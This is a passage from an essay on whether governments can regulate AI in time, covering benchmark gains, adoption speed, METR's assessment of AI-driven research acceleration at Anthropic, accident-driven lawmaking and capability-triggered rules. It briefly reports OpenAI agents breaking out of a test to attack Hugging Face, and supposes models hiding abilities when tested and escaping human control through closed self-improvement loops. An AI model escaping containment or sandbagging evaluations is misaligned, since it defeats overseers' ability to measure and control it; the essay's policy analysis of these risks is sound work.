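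AI changed a great deal in less time than any of these laws took. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best AI score on its hardest tier was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier in September 2026. A legislator who wrote a rule around what AI could do in the summer of 2025 would have faced a very different technology 14 months later.

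But the comparison doesn't show that AI became dangerous at the same speed. A model can solve every problem in FrontierMath without being able or inclined to hurt anyone. Scores on a fixed test also tend to rise quickly once models can handle problems of middling difficulty, then level off near the maximum. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that the easiest tasks to test are the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates in the American bar exam, but that was very weak evidence that it could practise law.

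How much time governments have depends on when AI becomes dangerous. People who have thought hard about this disagree by decades.

### The case that there is plenty of time

Narayanan and Kapoor think society will take decades to absorb AI, however fast the models improve. Somebody has to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity went through the same stages. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, economists could find little sign of electricity in the productivity statistics, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

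The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued in 2025 that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while developers build it. If so, governments would have many chances to intervene after an invention and before its effects. In its view, this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because much of what limits an AI system lies outside it and would remain however much the system improved its own design.

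Kapoor and Narayanan's latest statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published on November 10, 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani launched a research organisation called STABL. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to set the pace. They also report an experiment in which AI agents tried to do open-ended research and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

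Software companies offer some further evidence for this view. Narayanan observed in a September note that many of them now have AI write nearly all their code. The companies still need software engineers, although a year earlier people had expected this much AI coding to make them obsolete. They release software somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that their users are better off. Governments can also slow adoption in high-stakes uses when they see a problem, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 and when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026.

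AI developers' sales are evidence against slow adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Customers probably wouldn't pay so much for something they hardly used. But a company can spend heavily on coding tools without using AI in a power station, so rapid sales growth casts more doubt on slow adoption in general than on slow adoption where mistakes can kill.

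### The case that the danger starts in the laboratory

Slow adoption by customers matters much less if the developer uses its own AI. Many people who expect trouble soon are worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks their view into three predictions: AI will soon do most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is a good reason to doubt the third prediction, but it does little to prevent the first two from coming true inside one company.

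The best public evidence on the first prediction is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and AI probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

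Doubling the pace may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies an enormous increase in what each researcher gets done. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. If computing power still contributes one, methods must now contribute three to bring the total to four. Research into methods has to go about three times as fast.
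2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power hasn't grown any faster, going three times as fast takes 3², or nine, times as much work. Going twice as fast would take four times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more work, perhaps ten times the old amount.

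Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra writes that if better models keep speeding up the research that produces the next ones, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of this at about a third on the current path. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered alarmist. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit a bottleneck.

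They could well be wrong. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate mostly reflects tasks with clear answers, the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want investors to hear that its research is speeding up, though it would be less keen for regulators to hear it.

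Narayanan objects that automating tasks is a long way from automating research. He expects people to keep the parts of the work that are hard to specify, and thinks this human bottleneck will slow AI down and help keep it under control. But his view of self-improvement has shifted. In 2025 he and Kapoor said that it wouldn't change their argument. In a July 2026 conference talk, he said that their framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement arrived (Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*). In September he wrote that human control could break down in a fully closed self-improvement loop, with no people in it. He still doesn't think AI is anywhere near an intelligence explosion. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how near such a loop is, and METR's redactions make that very hard for outsiders to judge.

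The attack on Hugging Face also counts against the idea that risks arise only in deployment, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Hugging Face noticed the attack and survived it, showing the kind of resilience they recommend. It is unclear whether that resilience would be enough against a much more capable system.

If the pessimists are right about the pace of AI progress, even quick legislation looks slow. California took 23 months to go from its first bill to a law in force. At double the old pace, developers would make almost four years' worth of progress in that time.

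### Waiting for a warning

Many people hope that an accident will frighten governments into acting before anything worse happens. The election forecaster Nate Silver predicts that one major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation would very quickly change what politicians are willing to consider, though he says he isn't highly confident. Congress can act quickly. Ten weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, it passed a law putting the federal government in charge of airport security. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks people in the AI industry underestimate how fast Congress can move, and that those who give up on legislation will be left trying to persuade companies to slow down voluntarily.

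The incidents of 2026 are a modest test of this hope. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could contribute to biological weapons. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. Martin attributes a broad shift in public opinion to the incidents and the growing number of warnings.

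Politicians responded to the incidents within months. Six companies signed the White House Accord at the end of September. On November 18, California published a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier. According to Hashim and colleagues, it recommends giving the state power to cap AI's self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The next day, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set national minimum rules and treat self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. But the Accord is voluntary and the others are proposals, so developers have few new obligations.

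One reason is that a mild accident can support opposite conclusions. People who already feared AI will take the Hugging Face attack as proof that developers can't control their models, while others can point out that the damage was limited, OpenAI paused its training and the industry learned something. An accident bad enough to settle the argument might be impossible to recover from.

A simple calculation illustrates how much the delay matters. Suppose serious AI accidents happen once a year on average, and one in ten is beyond repair. There is then a 90% chance that the first serious accident is one people can learn from. But the danger continues while governments work on their response. The chance of getting through the next T years without an irreparable accident is e^(−0.1T), so the chance that good rules arrive first is:

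0.9 × e^(−0.1T)

| Time from the first serious accident to effective rules | Chance that the rules come first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% |
| 2 years | 74% |
| 5 years | 55% |
| 14 years | 22% |

Americans waited fourteen years between the steamboat law that didn't work and the one that did. An accident can lead quickly to a law, but not necessarily a good one, particularly if the accident involved a different danger. For example, a law passed after a terrorist used a chatbot might do nothing about a model that escapes.

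The numbers are invented, and it is probably too optimistic to assume that the share of accidents that are irreparable stays at one in ten. A system that behaved well until it was powerful might cause no small accidents. Weaker models would still have accidents, but as models became more capable, a growing share of the accidents could be irreparable.

### Rules that start when a test does

Governments could instead pass a law now whose strictest duties begin only when a model shows a particular ability. Legislators would act while change is still easy, and developers would face little burden unless the danger appeared. This would partly avoid Collingridge's dilemma.

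Stock markets already have rules like this. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Five weeks later, regulators approved a rule that automatically paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. Regulators could approve the rule within weeks because they already had the power to make such rules.

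An equivalent for AI would need an ability to test for, someone trustworthy to run the test, and a consequence. Developers' own safety policies have included such thresholds since 2023, but the developers can rewrite them. With the power that California's report recommends, the state could impose a consequence that a company couldn't remove. Hashim and colleagues mention another option, limiting the share of a developer's computing power that goes into research.

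There is surprisingly wide agreement that testing for AI self-improvement would be sensible. Narayanan considers a closed loop of AI research a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power behind a model, which current laws use. OpenAI says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, such self-improvement isn't inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

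Anthropic has, in effect, already tried a trigger of this kind, and the results are not very encouraging. As Cotra describes its policy, the company crosses a threshold when its models are improving at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic told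 investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

An automatic limit on research speed-up would create a conflict of interest even if Anthropic is honest. If a speed-up of 2 halted a company's research, billions of dollars for the company would depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, and the company would also hold most of the evidence. Measuring the speed-up also takes time. METR was comparing the year to October 2026 with earlier periods, so an automatic rule based on its method might take effect months after research had accelerated.

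A law could allow for some of this. It could give outside evaluators full access to the data and the right to publish their conclusions, and it could require the developer to prove that it was below the line, rather than the government to prove that it was above. It could also start with mild consequences, so that a measured speed-up of 1.5 might bring in permanent inspectors, for example, and only a speed-up of 2 would limit research. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, but an unnecessary inspection is much easier to reverse than an unnecessary halt.

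Two weaknesses would remain. A model that recognised the test might hide its ability, and legislators can only write triggers for dangers that someone has already thought of.

The law containing the trigger also has to take effect in time. California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January 2027. Ordinary California bills take effect on January 1 of the following year, so a law passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. That is about two months after the end of the year in Cotra's naive extrapolation. The legislature could make the law apply immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses.
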